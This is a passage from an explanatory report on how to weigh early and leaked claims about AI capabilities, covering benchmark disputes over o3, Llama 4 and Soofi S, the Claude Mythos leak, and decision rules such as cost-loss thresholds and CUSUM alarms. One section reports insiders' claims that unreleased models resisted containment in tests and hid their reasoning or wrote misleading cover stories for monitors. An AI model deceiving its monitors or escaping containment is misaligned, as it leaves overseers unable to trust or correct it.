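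The first three cases below date from 2024 and 2025 and no longer reflect what AI models can do. The best models now score above 90% on the test that caused the first dispute.

### A score from a model nobody could use

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI got over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer), according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

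Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested o3 itself when OpenAI released it four months later. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported a score of about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work). It may also have used a different set of problems, since the collection had grown from 180 to 290. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcement contained two scores for o3, one of at least 25% and one of 10% or less. People repeated the higher score, although the lower one, which Epoch later confirmed, was public from the start.

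OpenAI had also paid for the test. When this came out in January 2025, Fortune (2025) advised readers to examine the company's next release very closely. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and that Epoch had not explained the relationship clearly enough. OpenAI had therefore funded the test, run it on its own model and chosen which score to emphasize, though this doesn't show that it cheated.

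On another test, an outside group confirmed o3's December results, but the released model scored lower. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, sets abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI models. It verified that the preview of o3 solved 76% of them with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. In April, the released o3 solved 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that OpenAI had released a different model, adjusted for chat and given less computing power. The preview had also been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which includes these puzzles.

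Which score matters depends on the decision. A customer in April needed the lower figures, but an official worried about what OpenAI had in its laboratory needed the higher ones, because the company had a model that could reach them if it spent enough on computing.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to the test addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the 25% and 10% figures are not scores on the current version.

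The top score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so concluding in April that AI was stuck near 10% was a worse mistake than believing the earlier 25% figure.

### Second place for another model

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, attributed Maverick's score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

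The model people could download was not the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reported LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to please human voters. LMArena also published over 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, and it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. Within about a week of the launch, the standard version was also on the list, in 32nd place.

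Meta had also tested many variants privately on LMArena before the launch; *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27. The site let a few favored companies do this and publish only the score they liked best. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would have been about two standard deviations too high by luck alone. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. Their account of the private testing is based on voting records, so readers don't have to rely on their impartiality.

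Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said as he was leaving the company that its benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. Meta's head of generative AI denied the more serious accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

Maverick was still a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 at its release on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Independent testers also made mistakes about the Llama 4 models. Artificial Analysis first gave the smaller one, Scout, 36 points on its own index, then raised the score to 43 after it began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Anyone who had used the first score to correct Meta's claims would have overcorrected.

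### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are still open. On October 17, 2025 (Mein-MMO, *AI seemed to have found “solutions for ten previously unsolved problems*), Mark Sellke of OpenAI posted about what GPT-5 had found there. He referred to ten problems "listed as open" (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

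Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which he had not known about. The claim had been discredited by October 20, when Fortune (2025) covered the story, and Weil deleted his post. Sellke's wording was accurate, but a colleague with a larger audience introduced the error by repeating it without the qualification.

Some people then overreacted in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But by February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Scientific American found that most of this was literature search, although in many cases the models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions. Semafor's *AI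 solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) identified at least two cases that went beyond searching. In May, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) described two significant solutions within a month. Liam Price, an amateur, had obtained one of them by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

When a claim turns out to be unfounded, a forecaster should return to roughly the estimate she had before she heard it, because losing evidence for a capability is different from gaining evidence against it. She should go lower only if she thinks a company with real proofs would have shown those instead. That argument was weak in October 2025, because OpenAI's staff had been excited about a search tool and described it badly.

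Even the real successes are easy to overrate. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a mathematician who tracks AI's contributions to these open math problems, warns that they differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that few people ever tried the easier ones. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years only because nobody worked on it.

### Test questions in the training data

On July 13, 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, a model whose training data anyone could inspect. The consortium reported that Soofi S had the best English and German scores of any fully open model and scored 9.6 points higher than an Nvidia model of the same design on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

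People who looked through the training data for Soofi S, a German consortium's open 30B model, found rephrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark. The consortium had meant to include only practice material, but its software chose files by their labels. GPQA has no practice material, and its only file of questions is labeled "train" by default. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that by July 24 the consortium had published a correction, dropped GPQA and recalculated the overall results for all 16 models in the comparison. The order of the models didn't change, so Soofi S still ranked first overall, but it lost its claimed lead in science.

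The consortium had watched the GPQA score during training and seen nothing odd. The score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, about as smoothly as scores on uncontaminated tests. A forecaster looking for sudden jumps as a sign of contamination would have missed this case too. If the data had been secret, outsiders would probably never have found the problem.

The team also caught an error that had made Soofi S look far too weak. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the team's test software cut off long solutions before they reached an answer, and the model scored 9.8%. With a higher length limit, it scored 79.4%.

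### The Mythos draft

The best-known leak of 2026 was accurate in most respects. On March 26, Fortune found that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable because its publishing software made uploads public by default. One was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected other models to follow that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

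The draft was shown to be real within hours. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two outside security researchers had located the material separately and that Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing the model. There were two versions of the draft, one for each candidate name. In the second, Anthropic had changed the name to Capybara in the title and text but left "Claude Mythos" in the subtitle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). A forger would be less likely to leave that inconsistency.

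The confirmation gave much less support to the claim about hacking, since it came from the company that had written the draft. Investors sold shares in cybersecurity companies without waiting for more evidence. By the following afternoon, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had each fallen about 5.5%, Netskope 6.3% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Sharecast News (2026). Analysts at the bank Berenberg called the sell-off "harsh" and distinguished between companies that find flaws in code, such as Tenable, and companies that protect systems while they run, such as Palo Alto Networks. A model that is good at finding flaws threatens the first kind more directly. Tenable fell furthest, but investors sold both kinds.

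XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) asked why Anthropic had leaked its own files if it had such powerful security tools. It concluded that the company couldn't use its tools, had exaggerated them, or had leaked the draft deliberately. But the leak came from a wrong setting in a publishing system, which is very weak evidence about what an AI model can do, and the model turned out to be very capable.

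There is no correct share price to compare the fall against, because an investor who believed the whole draft could reasonably have bought the shares, expecting frightened customers to spend more on security. XTB also attributed the fall partly to a second Anthropic product, a security tool for programmers, so not all of it was a response to Mythos.

Better evidence arrived within a month. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave about 40 companies access. Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Mozilla's April 21 announcement that it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla maintains the browser and can tell real flaws from false ones, so this was good confirmation that the model could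 find them. OpenAI's Sam Altman nevertheless dismissed Anthropic's promotion of the model as "fear-based marketing".

A count of flaws in one browser doesn't show that Mythos was far ahead of every other model, because nobody had tested rival models with the same access and effort. Any lead it had was brief. By late June, the US government was asking OpenAI to limit a model because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic had correctly predicted that more such models were coming.

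An accurate leak can still lead to a bad forecast if people extend it too far. After the April announcement, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Anthropic's own capability scores. Anthropic had estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it changed one model later. Using the larger factor, the blog treated the two months before Mythos Preview as 8.6 months of ordinary progress. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every three months, that is about 2.9 doublings, which takes the 12-hour tasks of Opus 4.6 to 87 hours:

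12 × 2^(8.6/3) ≈ 87

METR later estimated at least 16 hours, which doesn't rule out 87 hours but supports a much more modest claim. The weak point in the calculation is the factor of 4.28, which depends almost entirely on the last model in the series. A trend line that starts just before an unusually high point will be steep. The blog warned that its numbers were extremely uncertain and that Mythos was probably an outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

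### Real tables that are still drafts

The Mythos draft contained a forecast and some descriptive language. Companies revise benchmark scores until the last minute and sometimes after publication, so a leaked table of exact numbers may be less reliable than it looks. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, the advance copy it sent reporters listed a score of 98.6% on ARC Prize's newest test, and the published page listed 99.99%. ARC Prize's own result, under particular conditions, was 99.9%. Fortune (2026) also compared successive versions of the page and found that one score for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day.

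OpenAI replied that adjustments between draft and final version are normal, which is probably true. Still, a genuine screenshot from that afternoon would have been about five points too high or too low, depending on when someone took it. If two models are two or three points apart in a leaked table, forecasters shouldn't conclude much from their order.

### What employees say about unreleased models

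One important claim is still unresolved. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The article contains claims about what the models can do and about whether anyone can control them, and the evidence for the two is very different.

The sources reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. There is already good evidence for this. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and anyone with the training can check the proof. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. The chart that Anthropic published ten days later, which includes its unreleased November model, also supports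 the claim, though the measurement is the company's own. Mills also reported that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

The safety claims are harder to check, partly because they are of several kinds. Some are observations, such as the sources' reports that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An outside evaluator with access to the models could repeat such tests, and the official could ask both companies for the records today.

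Another claim is that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Two dozen people can't show how common that view is at companies with thousands of staff, and some of them may have seen the same few alarming tests. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would show how common the belief is, but not whether it is correct.

Whether a model is safe to release depends on the model, its safeguards, who gets access and how much risk people will accept. If Anthropic releases the November model next spring and nothing goes wrong, the employees may still have been right in November, because the safeguards may have improved since then. If Anthropic never releases it, the reason may be that it costs too much to run. To make the claim testable, someone would have to specify the details, for example by asking whether outside testers can get dangerous help from the November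 model with its November safeguards.

In the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute the gap in capability. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security. Anthropic thereby concedes part of the employees' concern, since a model that nobody can contain is already dangerous inside the company.

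### How long the checks took

| Early claim | Who selected the evidence | Reaction | What later checks found | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 scores over 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | OpenAI, which ran the test | Excitement, then doubts about OpenAI's funding of the test | The released model scored about 10% | About 4 months |
| Llama 4 Maverick is second on Chatbot Arena (April 2025) | Meta, after testing 27 private variants | Complaints from other testers within days | The public version ranked 32nd | About a week |
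| GPT-5 solved 10 open Erdős problems (October 2025) | OpenAI staff | Celebration, then ridicule | The solutions were already in print | 3 days or less |
| Mythos is far ahead at hacking (March 2026) | Anthropic wrote the draft, and reporters chose the passages | Security shares fell 5% to 8% | It found hundreds of real flaws, but its lead is unproven | Under 4 weeks |
| Soofi S leads open models and does well in science (July 2026) | The consortium | Outsiders searched its training data | It had trained on rephrased science questions, but kept first place overall | 11 days |
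| Unreleased models are too powerful to release safely (November 2026) | Employees, other insiders and a reporter | Statements from both companies | Strong evidence on capability, little on safety | Unresolved |

Nearly all of the four-month delay in the first row came from waiting for access to o3, since Epoch published its score within days of the model's release. The delays for Llama 4 and Soofi S were only days because anyone could download the models. The official can't shorten a test by much, but a rule that gives outside testers early access could remove most of the delay in cases like o3.

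Mathematics is unusual because readers can check a proof without access to the model or knowing who or what wrote it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

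About 45% of the papers came with proofs in computer code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This is usually quick, even when an expert would need weeks to read the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one mathematicians care about, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. The other 55%, roughly 400 manuscripts, needed human readers, so the three withdrawals after one day were unlikely to be the final count of errors.

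The proofs that GPT-5 found for the Erdős problems were sound. The mistake was calling the problems unsolved, which Lean would not have caught. In September 2026, Epoch AI designed a benchmark that avoids this mistake. Bloom chose 68 significant problems that were open in August, and Epoch stated them in Lean and set a fixed budget for each attempt (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). This leaves little room to dispute whether a model solved a problem, though people can still argue about how important the solution is.

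Checks in other fields take longer. A program's maintainers can confirm a flaw within days, but they have good reason to keep the details private until they have fixed it, so everyone else waits weeks. In biology, even Anthropic's long laboratory trial produced an ambiguous result. No agreed test exists for whether a company can control a model.

Officials most need quick answers about weapons and loss of control, where checks are slowest. The staged response described earlier allowed 14 days for an urgent test. That is ample time to check a benchmark score, and probably enough to check a hacking claim if the testers have access, but a two-week test of a biological capability will often end without an answer. Officials should decide beforehand what to do if that happens, or people who want the case closed can use the deadline to close it.

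### Famous cases and ordinary ones

The cases in the table are there because many people remember them, so counting them doesn't show whether most early claims are inflated. Suppose 100 early claims appear and 80 are correct. If people keep retelling half of the 20 failures and a tenth of the 80 successes, the well-known cases will be 10 failures and 8 successes. A forecaster who learned from those cases would put the success rate at 44% instead of 80%. If people retold a larger share of the successes than of the failures, the forecaster's estimate would be too high.

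Mathematicians have begun to record AI's failures as well as its successes. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, including failed ones. It showed success rates of only 1% to 2% at a time when the successes were spreading widely online, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. OpenAI's October release also came with the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The two rates aren't comparable, since the models and problems were different, but either is more useful to a forecaster than a list of successes.

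A general register of early AI claims would need to record each claim when it appears, before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry should include the claim's exact wording, the model version and settings, who chose the evidence, and what result would count as confirmation. Without the exact wording, "listed as open" could become "previously unsolved" in the register, as it did online. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar rule for Chatbot Arena, which would have to permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

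The register should then record separately whether the document or announcement was genuine, whether the claim was true of the model the company tested, whether it was true of the model the company released, and whether any model reached the claimed level within a year. For o3 on FrontierMath, the announcement was genuine, the claim was probably true of the tested model but not of the released one, and a model reached the claimed level within a year. A single "true" or "false" column would hide the differences that forecasters most need to know about.

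With enough entries in the register, forecasters could estimate corrections for particular kinds of claim. The score OpenAI emphasized for o3 on FrontierMath was about 2.5 times the released model's score. On ARC Prize's puzzles, the preview's lower score was about 1.4 times the released model's score on its medium setting. Two ratios from one model are far too few for a general rule, but 50 pairs of announcement and release scores would show how much scores typically drop, and whether some companies' scores drop more than others'. Whoever keeps the register shouldn't work for any of the companies in it.

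## What a false alarm costs and what a delay costs

A register of past claims would help the official estimate how likely a leak is to be true, but she can't choose a response from that estimate alone. She also has to weigh the downsides of responding against the harm that the response would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple model for such decisions. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, and the chance of bad weather is *p*. Someone who does nothing loses *pL* on average, while someone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever the weather. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

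*p* > *C* / *L*

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which people should take whenever the forecast probability of that loss is above 10%. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004) reaches the same threshold for Aesop's shepherd boy. An alarm costs $60 because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf costs them $600 because it takes three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should cry wolf if he thinks there is a 10% chance of one, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false.

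Suppose a leak suggests that a model has a harmful capability, and testers need four weeks to check. If the model has the capability, it will do 60 units of harm in that time. An official could take a small step, such as warning hospitals to update their software, which costs 1 unit and halves the harm. A full pause costs 20 units and prevents all the harm. The table gives the average total of cost and harm for each response.

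| Probability of the capability | Do nothing | Small step | Full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 50% | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| 80% | 48 | 25 | 20 |

The small step prevents 30 units of harm if the capability is real, so it is better than doing nothing when the probability of that is above 1/30, or about 3%. The pause also prevents the other 30 units, but its downside is 19 units larger, so it is better than the small step only when the probability is above 19/30, or about 63%. If no small step were available, the pause would be worthwhile from about 33%. An effective measure with a small downside therefore raises the probability needed to justify one with a larger downside.

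In the invented case, the market price was 50 cents, and an official who allowed for overreaction might have used 37% instead. The small step is the best response at either figure, so she doesn't have to decide whether the traders overreacted.

If the harm doubles to 120 units, the two thresholds fall to about 2% and 32%. Doubling the checking time to eight weeks also doubles the harm, but it lowers the thresholds this much only if the costs stay fixed, and a pause usually costs more the longer it lasts. If both costs double too, the thresholds stay at 3% and 63%. If the hospitals need only one warning and only the pause becomes more expensive, the thresholds are about 2% and 65%. Slow checks are therefore a much stronger reason for measures with a one-time cost than for measures whose cost recurs every week.

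These figures include harm to everyone. If a developer would suffer only 20 of the 60 units itself and bear the full burden of the response, self-interest would justify the small step only when the probability is above 10%, and would never justify a pause.

### Evidence that arrives week by week

The official rarely gets all her evidence at once. She may see a leaked table in March, a test result in April and an employee's account in May, and after each one she must decide whether she has enough evidence to act.

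The statistician Abraham Wald published a method for this in 1945. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how it works. The tester adds the natural logarithm of each new likelihood ratio to a running sum. Evidence for the capability raises the sum, and evidence against it lowers the sum. The tester stops when the sum reaches either of two thresholds, concluding that the capability is present at the upper one and absent at the lower one.

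With thresholds at 3 and −3, each kind of error has a probability of at most about 5%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 9 adds 2.2, so two are enough to reach the upper threshold. A result with a ratio of 2 adds only 0.69, so the tester needs five, or more if some results point the other way. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, as long as the observations are independent and come from the same distribution.

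Wald's test suits a question with a fixed answer, such as whether last week's version of a model can break into a network. But developers keep training their models and giving them new tools, so a model that lacks a capability in March may have it by June. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major events, such as a release or a serious incident.

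In 1954 another statistician, E. S. Page, introduced a method for detecting a change at an unknown time. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the formula:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + log likelihood ratio)

The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a height *h*. The evidence tends to push the sum down before the change and up after it. The formula resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, because reassuring evidence about an old model would otherwise hide a problem with a new one. If a year of good results had taken a sum without the reset down to −20, and new evidence then added 0.5 a week, the sum would need 40 weeks to get back to zero.

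*Sequential change-point detection*, a 2022 review, gives formulas for both kinds of error in terms of the alarm threshold, *h*. The average delay is roughly *h* divided by the amount of evidence per week. The average time between false alarms, in weeks, is at least *e* raised to the power *h* and grows in proportion to it. With 0.5 units of evidence a week, a threshold of 3 gives an average delay of about 6 weeks and an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms. A threshold of 5 raises these to about 10 weeks and at least 148 weeks. The delay formula is more accurate for high thresholds, so the 6-week estimate is rougher than the 10-week one.

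Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice with simulated data whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

The right threshold depends on the response an alarm triggers. Suppose the capability is absent for two years and then appears. If the actual times between false alarms equal the minimums, a threshold of 5 produces about 4.5 fewer false alarms in those two years than a threshold of 3, but detects the capability four weeks later. If each alarm triggers only the small step, the higher threshold saves 4.5 units but allows 30 more units of harm, so the official should choose 3. If each alarm triggers a full pause, the higher threshold saves about 90 units and allows 60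 more units of harm, so she should choose 5. She can keep a single sum and attach a different response to each threshold, much like the ladder of responses described earlier.

A government would also want to watch more than one capability. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of methods for many streams of evidence, describes the usual aim as minimizing the delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen minimum. If an official ran ten independent sums, each with a threshold of 5, they would together produce a false alarm about every 15 weeks. To restore the average of 148 weeks between false alarms across all ten, she would need to raise each threshold by about 2.3, which adds nearly five weeks to the delay.

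### Feeding selected evidence into the sum

CUSUM works only if the sum tends to fall when nothing has changed. Selected evidence can make it rise.

In the earlier example, a source can choose among several tests and finds a flattering result 90% of the time if the model has the capability and 45% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose the source looks every week and releases any flattering result. A naive reader treats each release as a single honest test with a likelihood ratio of 9, so she adds 2.2 to her sum for each release and nothing in weeks without one. Even if the model lacks the capability, her sum rises by an average of 1 a week. It passes 3 with the second release, typically after four or five weeks.

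Using the correct ratio of 2 slows the sum's rise but doesn't stop it. Each release now adds 0.69, and a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm after about 11 weeks. Stopping the rise also requires subtracting something for each week without a release. Suppose the source has nothing to release in 10% of weeks if the model has the capability and in 55% if it doesn't. A silent week then has a likelihood ratio of 0.18 and lowers the sum by 1.7. With silent weeks counted, the sum falls by an average of 0.6 a week if the model lacks the capability and rises by an average of 0.45 if it has it.

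This correction works well only when the source releases results regularly. If just one flattering result in ten gets out, silence is almost no evidence either way, and the sum rises by less than 0.02 a week even when the capability is present, so it would take about three years to reach 3. An official who wants this kind of alarm should therefore run it on scheduled test results and use leaks to decide when to order an extra test.

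She must also count each source only once, because counting five reports of the same leaked table separately would add 3.5 to the sum and set off the alarm.

### Whether people stop listening

A false alarm may do further harm if people ignore the next warning. Researchers have studied this most closely for tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of warnings are not followed by a tornado. They call this share the false alarm ratio.

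*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Earlier warnings reduced casualties, and this effect was about the same size as the effect of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

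Unlike death records, surveys depend on memory, but they can show what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. Where a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18% lower. Yet people didn't seem to know their county's ratio. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms as very rare, at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. A ratio that people don't notice seems unlikely to change their behavior, so the counties may have differed in some other way. Only 11% of the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

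In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no cry wolf effect. They surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states online and compared the answers with county records. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report it. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, though 38% said they would second-guess them. Lim and colleagues advised forecasters who are undecided about a warning to issue it.

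Their survey relied on what people remembered doing or expected to do, and it covered one region. In the average county there, about 87% of warnings were false alarms, so the survey is weak evidence about places where most warnings are right. An official who now issues few false alarms might have more trust to lose than a forecaster in Alabama.

Experiments haven't settled whether false alarms make people less likely to follow weather warnings. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, presented a University of Washington experiment as the first evidence that they do. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that more false alarms had only a moderate effect and that fewer had no significant effect. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested missed alarms as well as false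 ones. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, people spent less on protection when the forecasts often gave false alarms. When the forecasts often missed dangerous seasons, people spent more, even after a "safe" forecast, because they no longer believed it. Similarly, if an official misses a dangerous AI model, people could stop trusting her when she says a later model is safe.

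Nautilus also describes an extreme case in Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state. The dam's siren gave eight false alarms in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. But the director of the town's senior center said the false alarms had left it better prepared.

Together, the studies make some loss of trust plausible, but they don't give a figure that applies to AI. But even a modest loss can matter. Suppose the small step is a public warning to hospitals, and a false alarm makes a tenth of them ignore the next genuine warning. If that warning would have prevented 30 units of harm, the false alarm causes another 3 units of harm. This raises the threshold for the small step from 3% to 12%. A private phone call to the developer has no such effect on hospitals, so its threshold doesn't change.

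Roulston and Smith calculated how far the threshold could rise. In one version of their model, every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold for issuing it, so only 10% obey if forecasters warn at 10%. When precautions cost very little compared with the loss, the best threshold in this model is 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. At 58%, warnings prevent about 38% of the expected loss, compared with about 10% at a 10% threshold.

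Roulston and Smith chose that relationship for its simplicity, and the surveys suggest that people are more forgiving of false alarms than it assumes. If high forecast probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, changing the threshold also reduces the total cost by less than 5%. American tornado forecasters have nonetheless raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to the Christian Science Monitor's 2017 article *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Their skill had not changed, so they were giving fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes and leaving people less time to take cover.

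Roulston and Smith themselves prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let people apply their own costs. An official could tell hospitals that there is a 10% chance the leaked table is right. Hospitals that can update their software overnight might do so, while those that would have to cancel operations could wait. If the capability turned out to be absent, some people would still call the warning false, but that would be unfair because the official had given only a 10% chance.

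### The value of waiting

The official can also postpone a decision until she knows more. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss rule to this choice. In its main example, the organizer of a Saturday event may have to cancel because of the weather. Canceling on Thursday is cheap, canceling on Friday costs more, and having to cancel on the day is worst. Friday's forecast will probably be better than Thursday's, so the organizer must judge whether the better forecast is worth the higher fee. That depends on the current probability of rain, how accurate the forecasts are, and how much they tend to change from one day to the next. Jewson and colleagues tested their method on real temperature forecasts, and it generally led to better decisions than simpler rules, though not in every setting.

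Whether the official should pause the model now or wait for a reliable test depends heavily on which mistakes she could undo. Suppose the test takes one week, and leave the small step aside. If the capability is real, the model does 15 units of harm in each of the four weeks it takes to build proper safeguards. The table shows how likely the capability must be before pausing now is the better choice.

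| | Harm builds up at 15 units a week | All 60 units become unavoidable in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| The pause costs 20 units at once, even if she lifts it early | 57% | 33% |
| The pause costs 5 units a week and she can lift it | 33% | 11% |

The top left figure shows the value of waiting. If customers leave for good as soon as the official pauses the model, a pause loses 20 units whether or not the capability is real. Waiting a week loses 15 units if the capability is real, but she then pauses only if she needs to. Her average loss is 35*p* if she waits and 20 if she pauses now, so she should wait unless *p* is above 20/35.

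The opposite case is harm that she cannot reverse, such as the theft of a model's weights. If thieves would steal the weights in the first week, a test result at the end of that week comes too late. The expected loss from waiting is then 60*p*, and a pause that she can lift after a week is worthwhile even when *p* is 11%. If she cannot reverse the pause either, the threshold is 33%, as in the basic cost-loss rule, because the test no longer helps her.

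Waiting is also pointless if no result could change the official's mind. A test that will probably be ambiguous, as Anthropic's long biology trial was, is worth much less than the table assumes. The thresholds in the left-hand column would then move towards those for a choice between pausing and doing nothing. Anyone considering a delay should therefore first ask what the official would do differently after each possible result.

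Jewson and colleagues also point out that an extra option can never lower the expected result for someone who chooses well. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 60 units of harm, and a pause would prevent it but do 20 units of harm itself. Having the power to order the pause is then worth 10 units more than having to do nothing. If the chance is 20%, the power is worth nothing that day, but the probability may rise later. A government therefore has reason to obtain the legal power to pause a model before it wants to use that power, provided it can trust itself not to use it badly.

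### Which costs anyone has measured

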